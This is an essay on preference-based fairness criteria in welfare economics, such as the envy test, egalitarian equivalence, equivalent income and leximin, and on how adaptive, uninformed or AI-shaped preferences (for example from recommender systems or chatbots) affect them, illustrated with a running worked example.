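# Adaptive and AI-shaped preferences in fairness criteria that respect preferences

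## How fairness can be judged from bundles and preferences alone

The theory of fair allocation, a branch of economics, studies how to divide resources fairly among people who want different things. Its criteria use what each person has and how they rank it against what they might have had instead, not how happy anyone feels. This lets a government compare a well-paid person in poor health with a healthy person on a low wage by their own views of what health is worth. But long deprivation can lead people to stop wanting what is out of reach, missing information can mislead them, and recommender systems and conversational AI may change what their users want. Whether the criteria still track fairness when preferences are shaped in these ways depends on how the criteria use them.

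### Bundles, orderings and indifference curves

A bundle is what a person has along every dimension that counts, such as income, health and the company of others. A preference ordering is that person's ranking of bundles from better to worse, ties included. An indifference curve joins all the bundles that the person finds equally good. The ordering ranks these curves but does not show how much better the bundles on one curve are than those on another.

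We will use a small example throughout. Income y is in thousands, and the company of other people c runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all the company a person wants). People rank bundles (y, c) by y × c^w, where w is the weight they put on company. When w = 0, only income matters, and the larger w is, the more a shortage of company counts. Ana has the bundle (12, 1) and Bea has (20, 0.5). Both have w = 1, so both score Ana's bundle at 12 and Bea's at 10. The scores only record the order of the bundles, so squaring them all would leave the rankings unchanged. Bea's indifference curve through her own bundle also passes through (10, 1) and (40, 0.25).

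### Why economists stopped comparing happiness

Marshall, Pigou and other early welfare economists judged policies by comparing the utility that different people would get from them. Hicks, Kaldor and others gave up such comparisons in the 1930s, as Marc Fleurbaey describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* (last revised May 2026). That left them only the Pareto principle, which ranks one allocation above another if everyone prefers it. Most policies hurt somebody, so the principle seldom helps to choose between them. In 1939 Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement whenever the gainers could compensate the losers. This test can rank allocation A above B and also B above A. It also favours the rich, who can offer large sums for whatever they want, and it can approve changes that leave the losers worse off, because the compensation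 need not be paid.

One could respond by going back to happiness, which surveys now measure routinely. *Inequality, income, and well-being* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2013) reviews several philosophers' objections to this, which are unrelated to measurement. For Rawls, people care about the content of their life projects, which is distinct from the satisfaction that follows from success. Dworkin objected that a satisfaction standard would compensate people for having expensive tastes. Sen pointed out that an ill-fed and ill-housed person may score high on happiness after learning to expect little. Sen's argument treats adaptation as a reason to distrust reported satisfaction, but it leaves open whether the person's ranking of bundles has also adapted.

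### The envy test and egalitarian equivalence

An allocation passes the envy test if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) credits Foley with introducing the idea in 1967. "Envy" here refers only to how a person ranks bundles, not to resentment. Bea ranks Ana's bundle above her own, so she envies Ana and the allocation fails the test. Ana does not envy Bea, even though Bea has the higher income.

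Giving everyone the same bundle prevents envy but is usually wasteful, since people with different tastes could all gain by trading. A better method is to give everyone the same budget and let them trade in a competitive market. Each person could have bought anyone else's bundle and chose not to, so no one envies anyone else. Under standard assumptions the outcome is also efficient, meaning no one can do better without someone else doing worse.

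The envy test only passes or fails an allocation, so it cannot compare two that both fail. Pazner and Schmeidler showed in 1974 that there may also be no efficient allocation that passes when people differ in productive skill and some of the most skilled strongly dislike working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that the test combines two demands that can conflict. People with the same preferences should end up on the same indifference curve, whatever their talents, and people with the same talents should get no special treatment because of their preferences.

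Pazner and Schmeidler proposed another standard, egalitarian equivalence, in 1978. An allocation meets it if people, even when they hold very different things, all find their own bundles exactly as good as an equal distribution in which everyone gets the same bundle. This standard fits well with solidarity, the idea that everybody should gain when technology improves or resources grow. Allocation rules that pass the envy test do not in general respect solidarity.

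An allocation can be egalitarian-equivalent without being envy-free. The 2025 paper on egalitarian-equivalent mechanisms gives an example with two identical objects and three people. One person values an object at 5, receives it and pays 5. The other two value it at 10, receive nothing and pay nothing. All three are indifferent between what they got and getting nothing for free, so the allocation is equivalent to an equal one. But the two who received nothing envy the first person, because they would each have preferred to get an object for 5.

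### Ranking every allocation

A government can rarely reach the best allocation, because it does not know people's preferences or skills and cannot target taxes precisely, so it needs to know which of two imperfect allocations is fairer. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, therefore look for social ordering functions. These rules take everyone's preference orderings and the total stock of goods (Ω) and return a complete ranking of all allocations.

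Their leading example turns egalitarian equivalence into such a ranking. It assigns each person the fraction λ of the total stock Ω that the person would find exactly as good as their actual bundle. An allocation then becomes a list of fractions, one per person, and the allocation whose lowest fraction is higher ranks higher. If the lowest fractions are equal, the second lowest are compared, and so on, a rule economists call leximin. With two people, fractions of 0.35 and 0.40 rank above 0.30 and 0.90.

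The fractions contain no information about satisfaction, although they look like amounts of well-being. Replacing one person's utility function with any other that ranks bundles in the same order does not change that person's λ.

Any such rule seems to run into Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow showed that no method can turn people's orderings into a consistent social ranking for every possible set of preferences while meeting three conditions: it must follow unanimous preference, have no dictator, and rank any two alternatives only by how people rank those two. Decancq and colleagues explain that the last condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, contains two separate restrictions. The first is that the method may use only orderings, not comparable utilities, and the second is that it may not consult anyone's view of a third alternative. Economists who brought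 back comparable utilities dropped the first restriction, whereas the theory of fair allocation drops only the second.

The example of Ana and Bea shows why this is reasonable. Suppose someone proposes to move 1,000 from Ana to Bea. Under Arrow's condition, the judge can know only that Ana is against the move and Bea is for it. Both facts would still hold if Bea had an income of 200,000 and all the company she wanted. The judge needs to know that both women would rather have Ana's present bundle than Bea's, which is a fact about another alternative, in which they swap bundles. *Fair social orderings* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet 2007) therefore lets the social ranking take account of the shape of people's indifference curves. A weaker form of independence, called unchanged-contour independence, still holds. It requires that the ranking of two allocations depend only on the indifference curves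 that pass through the bundles in those allocations, and not on the rest of each person's indifference map.

### From a mild taste for equality to absolute priority

Fleurbaey and Maniquet's "transfer among equals" requirement applies to two people with identical preferences, one of whom has more of every good than the other. It holds that moving some of each good from the richer to the poorer, without reversing their positions, makes things fairer. Fleurbaey and Maniquet restrict it to identical preferences because the general version, though it seems obvious, conflicts with the Pareto principle as soon as preferences differ. That conflict matters for the case for judging everyone by a common standard. The restricted requirement is about as weak as a concern for equality can be, since it covers only transfers in which nothing is lost and does not apply to people whose preferences differ.

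The legal scholar Matthew Adler, in his review *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, singles out two theorems. The first combines transfer among equals with unchanged-contour independence and Pareto indifference, which says that two allocations rank equally if everyone is indifferent between them. Any social ordering function that meets all three conditions must give absolute priority to the worse off of two equals, approving transfers between them however much is lost. For example, it must approve taking a thousand units of every good from the richer person to give the poorer one a single unit of each, provided the poorer one remains poorer.

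A criterion can reject a one-unit gain that requires a thousand-unit loss only if it has some measure of the distance between indifference curves. Levels of satisfaction would provide one, but the theory excludes them. The curves in between might help, but unchanged-contour independence rules out using them. Without a measure of distance, the criterion can still be based on who is on the lower curve, so the remaining option is to give that person priority.

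The second theorem makes it harder to avoid absolute priority for the worst off by rejecting that independence condition. It instead uses separability, which requires that people unaffected by a change have no influence on how the change is judged. It also extends the transfer requirement to people with different preferences when the poorer person's indifference curve lies entirely below the richer person's. Together with Pareto indifference, these requirements again imply absolute priority. They do not settle who the worst off are, and *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* stresses that many ways of identifying them fit the theorems, including some congenial to free-market libertarians.

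### Equivalent income

Fractions of a total stock of goods make little sense for health or friendship, so the usual measure for these dimensions is equivalent income. It requires a reference level for each dimension other than income, such as normal health. A person's equivalent income is the income that would make their situation exactly as good, by their own preferences, as their present bundle if every other dimension were at its reference level. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) places equivalent income in a wider family of measures that Fleurbaey introduced in 2009. Each measure in the family uses a series of ever larger sets of options, the same series for everyone. It matches each of a person's indifference curves with one of these sets and uses the size of the set as the measure of well-being.

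Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, derives equivalent income from a quantity that economists already estimate. Let u be any function that represents a person's ordering. Their willingness to pay W to move from their present level x to the reference level r is the sum that would leave them exactly as well off as before:

u(y − W, r) = u(y, x)

On the left side of the equation, the person is at the reference level with income y − W. This position is as good as their present one, so y − W is by definition their equivalent income.

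The reference level for company is c = 1. Bea would give up 10 of her income of 20 to reach it, since (20 − 10) × 1 = 20 × 0.5, so her equivalent income is 10. Ana already has all the company she wants and would pay nothing. Each person's equivalent income in this example is y × c^w.

| | Income | Company | Willingness to pay to reach c = 1 | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
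| Bea | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

Bea is worse off despite her higher income, so a leximin rule applied to equivalent incomes would move money from Ana to her. Each thousand transferred lowers Ana's equivalent income by 1 and raises Bea's by only 0.5, because money is worth less to Bea while she is short of company. The rule still requires the transfer because it gives absolute priority to the worse off. After a transfer of about 1.33, both have an equivalent income of about 10.67, and the total has fallen from 22 to 21.33. If the government could give Bea more company instead, that might be a better remedy.

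### The same-preference principle

Ana and Bea agree about which of them has the better life, and equivalent income ranks them the same way. Decancq and colleagues state the general rule as the same-preference principle. If two people share a preference ordering, the one whose bundle ranks higher in it is better off, however satisfied either feels. Even if Bea reports a satisfaction of 8 out of 10 and Ana reports 6, Bea is worse off on this principle because she would rather have what Ana has.

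Satisfaction scores violate the principle because they depend on people's aspirations as well as their bundles. Fleurbaey compares a person who is disappointed because they used to live even better with a person who has less but is content because their prospects are improving. Even if both prefer the first person's life, a policy that equalised satisfaction would take from the second person to give to the first. Decancq and colleagues mention people who return to good satisfaction scores after losing limbs but would still much prefer not to be disabled.

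Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-being measurement*, defend deferring to preferences on grounds of autonomy. If two people share a view of what makes a life go well, and an official ranks their lives contrary to that view, the official has replaced their judgment with another. This is a good argument against using raw satisfaction scores, but it is less clearly good when the circumstances being evaluated produced the shared view.

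### Choosing the reference level

Equivalent income depends on the reference level, and critics in the 1980s argued that this makes the measure arbitrary. Its defenders accept the dependence but reply that choosing the level is an ethical decision, which they prefer to make openly. When two people are both at the reference level, their equivalent incomes equal their actual incomes, so differences in their preferences don't affect the comparison. The defenders therefore suggest choosing a level at which comparing people by income alone seems right. Good health meets this condition, because hardly anyone would ask which of two healthy people with different incomes cares more about being healthy before deciding who is better off.

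Reference levels are harder to set for other dimensions. People differ in how much leisure they regard as normal, and Decancq and colleagues allow each person their own reference level in such cases. Fleurbaey thought a middle level would presumably be appropriate for social connections. Adler and Decancq mention the level of social interaction a person desires, and setting c = 1 in the example follows them.

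The choice of reference level can change who counts as worse off. In the example, equivalent income at reference level r is y × (c/r)^w. Suppose two people both have the bundle (16, 0.25), one with w = 1 and the other with w = 0.5. At r = 1 their equivalent incomes are 4 and 8, so the person who cares more about company counts as worse off. At r = 0.25 both have an equivalent income of 16, and below that the order reverses. A high reference level therefore gives priority to people who lack something and mind lacking it. The reference level doesn't affect who comes out ahead between Ana and Bea while they share an ordering, but it can once their orderings differ.

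### Adler's criticisms

Adler thinks the theory succeeds on its own terms, but he doubts those terms. Many egalitarians want to favour the worse off without imposing huge losses on others for a trivial gain to the worst off. If well-being were comparable between people, one could make this priority a matter of degree by transforming each person's well-being so that gains at lower levels count for more, then adding up the results.

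A rule with only moderate aversion to inequality in equivalent incomes can favour a transfer from poor to rich, as Blackorby and Donaldson showed in 1988. Fleurbaey gives an example of two people in less than good health, whose incomes are 100 and 200 and whose equivalent incomes are 80 and 150. Taking 10 from the poorer person and giving it to the richer changes their incomes to 90 and 210, and their equivalent incomes to 75 and 190. Under a moderately averse rule, this may count as an improvement. Leximin rejects it because the lowest equivalent income has fallen. Fleurbaey adds that favouring the transfer is less absurd than it looks, because both people are indifferent between their actual position and being healthy with their equivalent income. Anyone who would prefer 75 and 190 to 80 and 150 for two healthy people therefore has to accept the transfer here too. That seems a fair reply,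 though it leaves a choice between an extreme rule and one that can favour transferring income from poor to rich.

Another criticism is that Fleurbaey and Maniquet's leading rule depends on the total stock of goods, Ω. A change in the proportions of goods can alter the rule's ranking of two allocations even if no one's bundle or preferences have changed. Adler finds this puzzling, since a judgment of what is better should normally not depend on what is available. In their book, Fleurbaey and Maniquet partly answer this by arguing that a rule which ignores the stock may fail to choose an equal split even where an equal split is efficient. Adler replies that people with equal bundles and different preferences need not be equally well off. Equivalent income with a fixed reference level avoids the dependence on the stock, but anyone who uses it has to defend the choice of level.

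Adler also objects to unchanged-contour independence. If well-being is comparable, the distance between two of a person's indifference curves may well depend on the rest of the map, and there is no reason to forbid using that information. But this objection presupposes a measure of comparable well-being that respects diverse preferences, and Adler concedes that no method of constructing one is yet established. Adler favours a method that uses people's preferences over gambles. Two people can rank all riskless bundles identically but differ in the risks they would take, and equivalent income ignores this difference. That may matter less in practice than in theory. Adler and Decancq report a comparison by Decancq and Neumann, based on about 20,000 German respondents, in which gamble-based measures and equivalent income resembled each other more than either resembled income, an objective index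 or reported well-being. A later study of Russia, however, found substantial differences between these two kinds of measure.

### Taking the orderings as given

All of these criteria start from preference orderings that come from outside the theory. Decancq and colleagues take these preferences to be well-informed and well-considered ideas of a good life, which choices may fail to reveal. Fleurbaey means the deeper preferences that people would express with enough information and time to reflect. Adler and Decancq assume that someone has already corrected the preferences for misinformation and irrationality, and take no position on how. But nothing in the formulas tests whether preferences meet these conditions. Bea's equivalent income is 10 because her weight on company is 1, and the calculation would be the same whatever had given her that weight.

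## What makes a preference adaptive, uninformed or shaped by AI

Bea might put little weight on company because she has always liked solitude. Or she might have stopped wanting company after years without it, misjudged what her neighbours are like, or found that a chatbot fills her evenings. Philosophers have written most about people who stop wanting what they cannot have. They usually begin with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and calls them sour.

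### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1982), used the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarianism, which judges a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox does not want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

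Elster calls the process behind such preferences adaptive preference formation. When a person wants many things outside their feasible set (the options open to them), the tension is hard to live with, and a psychological drive relieves it by lowering those things in their ranking. The person neither chooses nor notices this change. It also tends to go too far, so that people end up wanting less than they could get.

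Some people do the opposite and want whatever they lack. Elster's example is someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, objects that this person can always move, so their options are the same in both cities and only where they live has changed. Preferences can therefore respond to a person's present circumstances even when the person has lost no options, which matters for chatbots.

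### Character planning, learning and precommitment

People can also deliberately fit their wants to their options, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning. Someone who sees that they are frustrated, and understands why, acts on a higher-order preference (a preference about which preferences to have). The results may also differ from those of sour grapes. In a less than perfect marriage, a man with sour grapes typically dwells on the faults of the women who rejected him, while a man who plans typically cultivates the good points of the one who accepted him. Elster thinks planning is compatible with autonomy and adaptation is not.

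It is hard to say exactly what makes adaptation bad. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that it cannot be bad merely because it is unconscious, since hunger and the wish to sleep also arise without conscious effort. Nor does a higher-order preference guarantee autonomy. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. Getting rid of them would hardly make her more autonomous. Colburn instead attributes the problem to influences of which the person is necessarily unaware.

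Preferences can also change through learning. Elster takes up Amartya Sen's example of a farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city but might come to prefer it there. Going back to the farm will restore the old preference if the worker has merely grown used to the city, but will not by itself do so if the worker has learned what city life is like. Elster treats reversibility as only a rough sign of which has happened, because addiction can be irreversible too. The difference matters for criteria that use only preference orderings. If the worker has learned, an evaluator can give more weight to the preference formed after trying both lives. If the worker's preferences follow location, the farm ranks higher on the farm and the city ranks higher in the city, and an evaluator with only these two orderings has no reason to pick either. Classical utilitarians could compare the total satisfaction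 in each place, but the theory of fair allocation excludes that information.

In precommitment, people restrict their options because of a preference they already have. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he cannot follow the sirens, and some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave on a whim. The processes can also mix. A couple who marry for this reason may later stay together only because the restriction has shaped what they want. Mongin discusses a soldier who asks to go to the front, giving up the option of staying safe, and who may also hope that combat will make him braver.

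### People who accept deprivation

Elster's definition concerns only how a preference forms, so even a preference for raspberries over grapes could meet it. Sen and Martha Nussbaum were concerned with poverty and oppression. Their work belongs to the capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, sets out how the accounts differ. Sen's account is psychologically close to Elster's, in that what is feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Sen bases his objection to judging well-being by happiness on this effect, and the objection also applies to judging it by the fulfilment of desires.

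Nussbaum starts from a list of central capabilities. For her, a preference is adaptive if a person does not want something on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, accepts that this means going against many women's preferences about their own lives, as well as men's preferences about women. Her approach softens the conflict because governments should secure the capability but leave people free not to use it.

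Under Serene Khader's 2011 definition, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and we do not think they would have formed it in better conditions. The fox's change of mind is adaptive for Elster but not for Khader, provided the fox can flourish without grapes. A girl who has never wished to go to school, because everyone around her assumes that school is for boys, is a clear case for Khader. She is a doubtful case for Elster, because his account involves a drive to relieve the frustration of an unmet wish, and she has no such wish. Rosa Terlazzo's later account combines bad circumstances with a loss of autonomy.

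Khader's definition fits the cases that worry most people better than Elster's does, but it requires a standard of flourishing that does not come from the person's own ordering. Khader keeps this standard vague and basic because, she argues, cultures agree more about basic flourishing than about the good life as a whole. She also warns that outsiders may mistake an external constraint for a state of mind, overlook a trade-off between parts of well-being, or fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture or class. Suppose a woman stays with a violent husband because she would be destitute without him. She may still rank a safe life on the same income far above the one she has. Her choice reflects how bad her options are and is no evidence that her ranking of bundles has changed.

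Feminist philosophers disagree about women who accept abuse. Some hold that these women are irrational, lack autonomy or act against their own identity, while others hold that accepting abuse can be a sound response to the available alternatives. Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, asked members of the public about a story in which a woman endures domestic violence. Respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her and tended to see these attitudes as rational, free and true to who she is. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Answers varied with respondents' gender and political orientation, but not with the story's cultural setting. The results are evidence against including irrationality in the ordinary meaning of an adaptive preference. But they are judgments about a fictional woman, so they don't show whether women in her position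 have changed what they want.

### Uninformed preferences

An uninformed preference rests on a false or missing belief about a bundle, and would change if the person knew the facts. One can also read the fable of the fox and the grapes this way, since in La Fontaine's version the fox mistakenly thinks the grapes are too green. Elster classes such mistakes as wishful thinking or rationalisation, and separates them from adaptation because they change how a person sees the situation but not what they value. For example, someone who misses a promotion might say that their superiors fear their ability, which is a false belief, or that the top job is not worth having, which is a changed preference.

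The two can look identical from outside. Suppose Bea's weight on company is still 1, but she wrongly thinks her neighbours are dull, so having all the company she wants (c = 1) seems to her only as good as c = 0.6. She scores Ana's bundle at 12 × 0.6 = 7.2, below the 10 she gives her own, so she does not envy Ana. If an economist asks what she would pay for as much company as Ana has, she answers about 3.3, since (20 − 3.3) × 0.6 is about 10. Taken at face value, that answer implies an equivalent income of 16.7 and a weight on company of only 0.26. A few evenings with the neighbours could correct the mistake and bring her equivalent income back to 10, whereas if her weight really were 0.26, learning more about the neighbours would not change her answer.

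New information can also change what a person values. A climber who hears that a friend has died on a mountain may learn nothing new about the risks and still no longer want to climb. The new preference is not uninformed, because correcting the climber's factual beliefs would not reverse it.

### AI-shaped preferences

A preference is AI-shaped if exposure to a recommender system or conversational AI has changed it, so that the person would have ranked the bundles differently without the exposure. This test is causal, like Elster's, and a preference can pass it without being faulty. A chatbot might correct Bea's mistake about her neighbours, and a recommender system might introduce her to music she comes to love.

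These cases differ from the fox's in two main ways. First, somebody else selects the influence, often for their own ends. Elster distinguished deliberate manipulation from adaptive preferences, which arise within the person. He also doubted that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content with little. Resignation is convenient for the rulers, but Elster thought it occurs because the subjects find frustration unbearable.

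That argument may not carry over to AI. Mongin explains the general rule behind it, which is that the benefits of a practice explain the practice only if they help to sustain it through some mechanism, as natural selection does for the organs of animals. The training of a recommender system could be such a mechanism. If certain videos make viewers want more like them, a system trained to increase viewing time will tend to show those videos, even if none of its engineers meant to change anyone's tastes. The company's gain would then partly explain what viewers want.

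The other difference is that AI can add options as well as remove them. The fox adapts to a lack of grapes, whereas a lonely person who starts talking to a chatbot has gained an option, and a change in their preferences might be learning. But a recommender system that offers millions of videos also selects the few that appear on the screen, so people can have more videos available and still end up choosing from a narrower set.

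### Satisfaction adaptation and preference adaptation

What matters most for fairness criteria is whether adaptation has changed a person's ranking of bundles or only how satisfied they feel. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, separate the two in a simple model. Satisfaction σ depends on three things:

σ = σ(f, R, A)

Here f describes the person's life, and R is their ordering of possible lives. A is the frame of reference they use to judge their own life, including their past and the people they compare themselves with. A person's survey answer also depends on passing influences, such as their mood that day. Satisfaction adaptation is a change in A while R stays the same. Preference adaptation is a change in R in response to what is available.

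Fleurbaey and colleagues imagine an average graduate in Iceland, with an income of $36,510 and a life expectancy of 81.5 years, and an average person without schooling in Sierra Leone, with $806 and 41.8 years. Both might have adapted to their circumstances and report the same satisfaction. Both would probably still prefer the Icelandic life, in which case the same-preference principle counts the Icelander as better off. The principle convincingly answers the problem of satisfaction adaptation, but it assumes that people's preferences, R, have not changed.

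Bea's case shows why that assumption matters. Suppose that after some years she reports a satisfaction of 7 instead of 4, but would still rather have Ana's bundle than her own. Her equivalent income remains 10. If instead her weight on company falls from 1 to 1/2, her equivalent income rises to 20 × 0.5^(1/2), or about 14.1, although she has the same bundle as before.

| | At the start | Satisfaction adaptation | Preference adaptation |
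|---|---|---|---|
| Bea's bundle | (20, 0.5) | (20, 0.5) | (20, 0.5) |
| Bea's reported satisfaction | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Bea's weight on company | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bea's equivalent income | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Ana's equivalent income | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Does Bea envy Ana? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who is worse off? | Bea | Bea | Ana |
| Transfer under leximin | 1.33 from Ana to Bea | 1.33 from Ana to Bea | 1.25 from Bea to Ana |

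After Bea's ordering changes, she prefers her own bundle to Ana's. Ana still prefers her own to Bea's, so the allocation passes the envy test. The leximin rule, which had favoured Bea, now takes money from her. Both results reverse once her weight drops below about 0.74, so it does not have to fall by half. Her willingness to pay for all the company she wants also falls, from 10 to 5.9, so a programme to reduce her isolation looks less worthwhile the longer she has gone without one. The same-preference principle cannot correct any of this, because Ana and Bea no longer share an ordering.

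### The same ordering from different causes

Bea's weight could fall to 1/2 because years of isolation set off the sour-grapes process, because a companion chatbot made other people seem like too much trouble, because she deliberately tried to become more self-sufficient, or because she discovered that she likes being alone. Her equivalent income is 14.1 in every case. Elster notes that we can't tell from preferences alone whether adaptation has shaped them.

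It may even be unclear whether the chatbot has changed Bea's ordering. If conversation with a chatbot counts as company, it might have raised her level of company from 0.5 to 0.71 while her weight stayed at 1. Her equivalent income would again be 14.1, and she would still pay 5.9 to have all the company she wants. But if Ana valued the chatbot the same way, she would now prefer Bea's bundle to her own, and the allocation would fail the envy test. The evaluator has to decide what counts as company before applying the test.

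The cause also affects whether the new weight makes sense. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) gives the example of a driver who ranks fuel efficiency above a handsome interior because of a long commute. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, the commute is still long, so the driver has no reason to care less about fuel efficiency. By the same argument, a lack of company gives Bea no reason to care less about it while her reasons for wanting it remain, though learning that she enjoys solitude would give her one.

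Elster tentatively suggests detecting preferences that are not autonomous by comparing a person's orderings before and after their options change. An autonomous person may become indifferent between two things, but should not reverse a strict preference. Bea reverses one, because she used to rank (12, 1) above (20, 0.5) and now ranks it below. But learning can also cause such reversals, and Mongin finds one in Elster's own discussion of the Industrial Revolution. Elster imagines people who preferred pre-industrial life before industrialisation and industrial life after it, and welcomes the change as a release from adaptive preferences.

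Another of Elster's tests concerns the person's options. If a person wants something and knows she is free to have it or not, then necessity has not shaped the want. Bea cannot pass this test while she is isolated, because she has no company to turn down. She would pass if she had friendly neighbours and still preferred her chatbot. Elster adds that the test rules out only adaptation, and that other disreputable processes may still have produced the want.

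## The case for taking preferences as given

An evaluator who takes preferences as given uses people's present orderings to judge who is worse off, and does not discount an ordering because of how it came about. The evaluator can still correct plain mistakes of fact, such as Bea's belief that her neighbours are dull, but cannot restore the weight she used to give to company merely because isolation lowered it.

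### The ordinal reply to Sen

Sen's example of an ill-fed person who has learned to take pleasure in small mercies seems to force an unpleasant choice between accepting that the person is doing well and overruling their view of their own life. The economist Richard Layard, who wants governments to judge policy by happiness, prefers to believe people who say they are content, because he thinks overruling them is playing God. Fleurbaey and colleagues think both sides have missed a third option. Under the same-preference principle, a contented poor person who would rather have a rich person's life still counts as worse off than the rich person. This doesn't overrule the poor person, who shares that judgment.

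Fleurbaey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to economic growth. Average satisfaction has stayed fairly stable in most countries while incomes have risen, and some people conclude that growth does little good. Yet people in the 1960s would presumably have accepted at once if offered twice the real income, mobile phones, the internet and about ten more years of life, and people in the 2000s would strongly resist going back. Even if both groups knew that their satisfaction would soon return to its usual level, their preference would not be a mistake. These answers are imagined, but it is hard to believe that many people would answer differently.

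Satisfaction surveys can still help to reveal how people rank bundles. Fleurbaey and colleagues used answers from 5,340 Russians who rated their satisfaction with life on a five-point scale in 2000. A characteristic affects how people rank bundles if it changes how much health adds to satisfaction compared with spending. If it lowers satisfaction equally at every bundle, it affects only how they rate their lives. Better health raised satisfaction less among young people than among older ones, and unemployment lowered satisfaction mainly among people with higher education. The method separates preferences from aspirations but takes the preferences as given. If isolation had made people care less about company, the estimates would include that reduced weight.

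Fleurbaey and colleagues do not claim that every ordering deserves respect. They accept that people may lack information or may have been conditioned by questionable social customs. They add that satisfaction scores would be a poor way to correct a flawed ordering, and Bea's case supports this. If her weight on company fell to 1/2 and her satisfaction also rose, switching to satisfaction would make her look even better off. But using her ordering does not help her either, since leximin still takes money from her to give to Ana once her weight has fallen. A defender of this result needs some other reason to call it fair.

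### Responsibility for ends

A possible reason, offered by Rawls and Dworkin, is that people are responsible for their own ends. For Rawls, society owes each person a fair share of resources and opportunities, and each person decides what to do with it. Arneson explains in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice* that under this rule people bear the bad effects of holding their values, and society need not compensate them.

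Rawls argued in 1982 that if citizens ranked one another's whole situations, values included, on a single shared scale, they would have to be willing to exchange their convictions and loyalties whenever different ones promised a higher place. He called such people "bare persons" and thought they would have no character or way of life of their own. Dworkin observed that people do not regard their convictions as handicaps. Someone who gives a third of her income to her church has less to spend, but she would find it odd to be pitied for her faith or to ask her neighbours to make up the difference. Dworkin did count a craving as a handicap if the person would rather be without it. His principle of authenticity also requires that people have had a fair chance to form their convictions.

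If Bea now thinks of solitude as part of who she is, that is a good reason not to treat her preference as an injury, but a weaker reason to make the transfer to Ana. Arneson notes that Rawls's rule also protects good fortune, so society may not take away what a person gains from her values. Bea has moved up the ranking only because her values changed. Rawls compares people by primary goods, which are general-purpose resources such as income, and by that measure her claim would not have changed.

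Equivalent income, by contrast, gives Bea's isolation less weight once she cares less about company. Its defenders can reply that isolation is a circumstance and that Bea is the best judge of how bad it is for her, but the isolation has also altered her judgment.

### Preferences that people did not choose

Arneson, G. A. Cohen and John Roemer object that people are no more responsible for preferences their upbringing gave them than for their parents' wealth. Cohen argued that egalitarians should draw the line between choice and luck, rather than between preferences and resources. On this view, a person with an expensive taste has a claim to compensation if she could not have avoided acquiring it and cannot now get rid of it.

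Roemer proposed applying the idea to effort by sorting people into groups with similar circumstances and holding each person responsible only for where they stand within their own group. The same method could apply to Bea's weight on company. Suppose the typical weight is 1/2 among people as isolated as she is and 1 among people with plenty of company. Bea is typical of her group, so an evaluator would give her the other group's typical weight of 1. Her equivalent income would go back to 10, and Ana would again owe her a transfer.

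Arneson also thinks that Rawls's division of labour fails, because people's incomes depend on their values and choices as well as their starting points. A talented and charming person who prefers leisure to money may have a low income and a very good life, yet Rawls's principle groups that person with people who can barely find work. Rawls later proposed counting leisure as a primary good, but Arneson does not think this solves the problem. One repair would be for society to give everyone a fair share at a "canonical moment", the start of adulthood, and then hold them responsible for what follows, including any experiences that change their values.

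That rule would excuse Bea if she had grown up without company and learned as a child not to expect any, but would hold her responsible for a preference she acquired from a chatbot at forty. This may be reasonable if she knew the risk, since she would then have taken a gamble she could have declined, which Dworkin calls option luck. However, the rule would also hold her responsible for a preference she formed because an illness isolated her at forty, after the canonical moment, even though she would have had no more control over the illness's effects than a child.

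Defenders of responsibility for ends can reply that choices have causes too. Rawls remarked that even a person's willingness to make an effort depends on happy family and social circumstances. If upbringing cancels responsibility for preferences, it should also cancel responsibility for the choices people make because of them, which would leave Cohen and Roemer nothing to hold anyone responsible for. Arneson reads Rawls's point as a claim about evidence, not as part of a general denial of free will. On his reading, what people control and what they don't are so mixed together that public institutions cannot tell which produced a given result, such as Bea's taste for solitude.

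This reply shows only that the two kinds of responsibility face the same difficulty, and a sceptic could respond by rejecting both. *Justice and Solidarity* (2015) offers a way out by arguing that any acceptable idea of personal responsibility depends on a theory of justice, so it cannot limit such a theory, as is usually assumed. For Rawls, the kind of social unity that suits a liberal society determines what citizens are responsible for. Citizens can then be responsible for their ends without having made an uncaused choice, which avoids the regress.

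This seems to be the best version of the argument, but it protects Bea's new preference only if society has given her a fair share, since Rawls asks people to answer for their ends on that understanding. That condition is met if she lost her company through bad luck under fair institutions, but not if she was isolated because her town excluded people like her. In that case, her fellow citizens can hardly cite her modest wants as a reason to owe her less. The argument is therefore weakest in the cases of injustice that worried Sen and Nussbaum.

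### Every preference has a history

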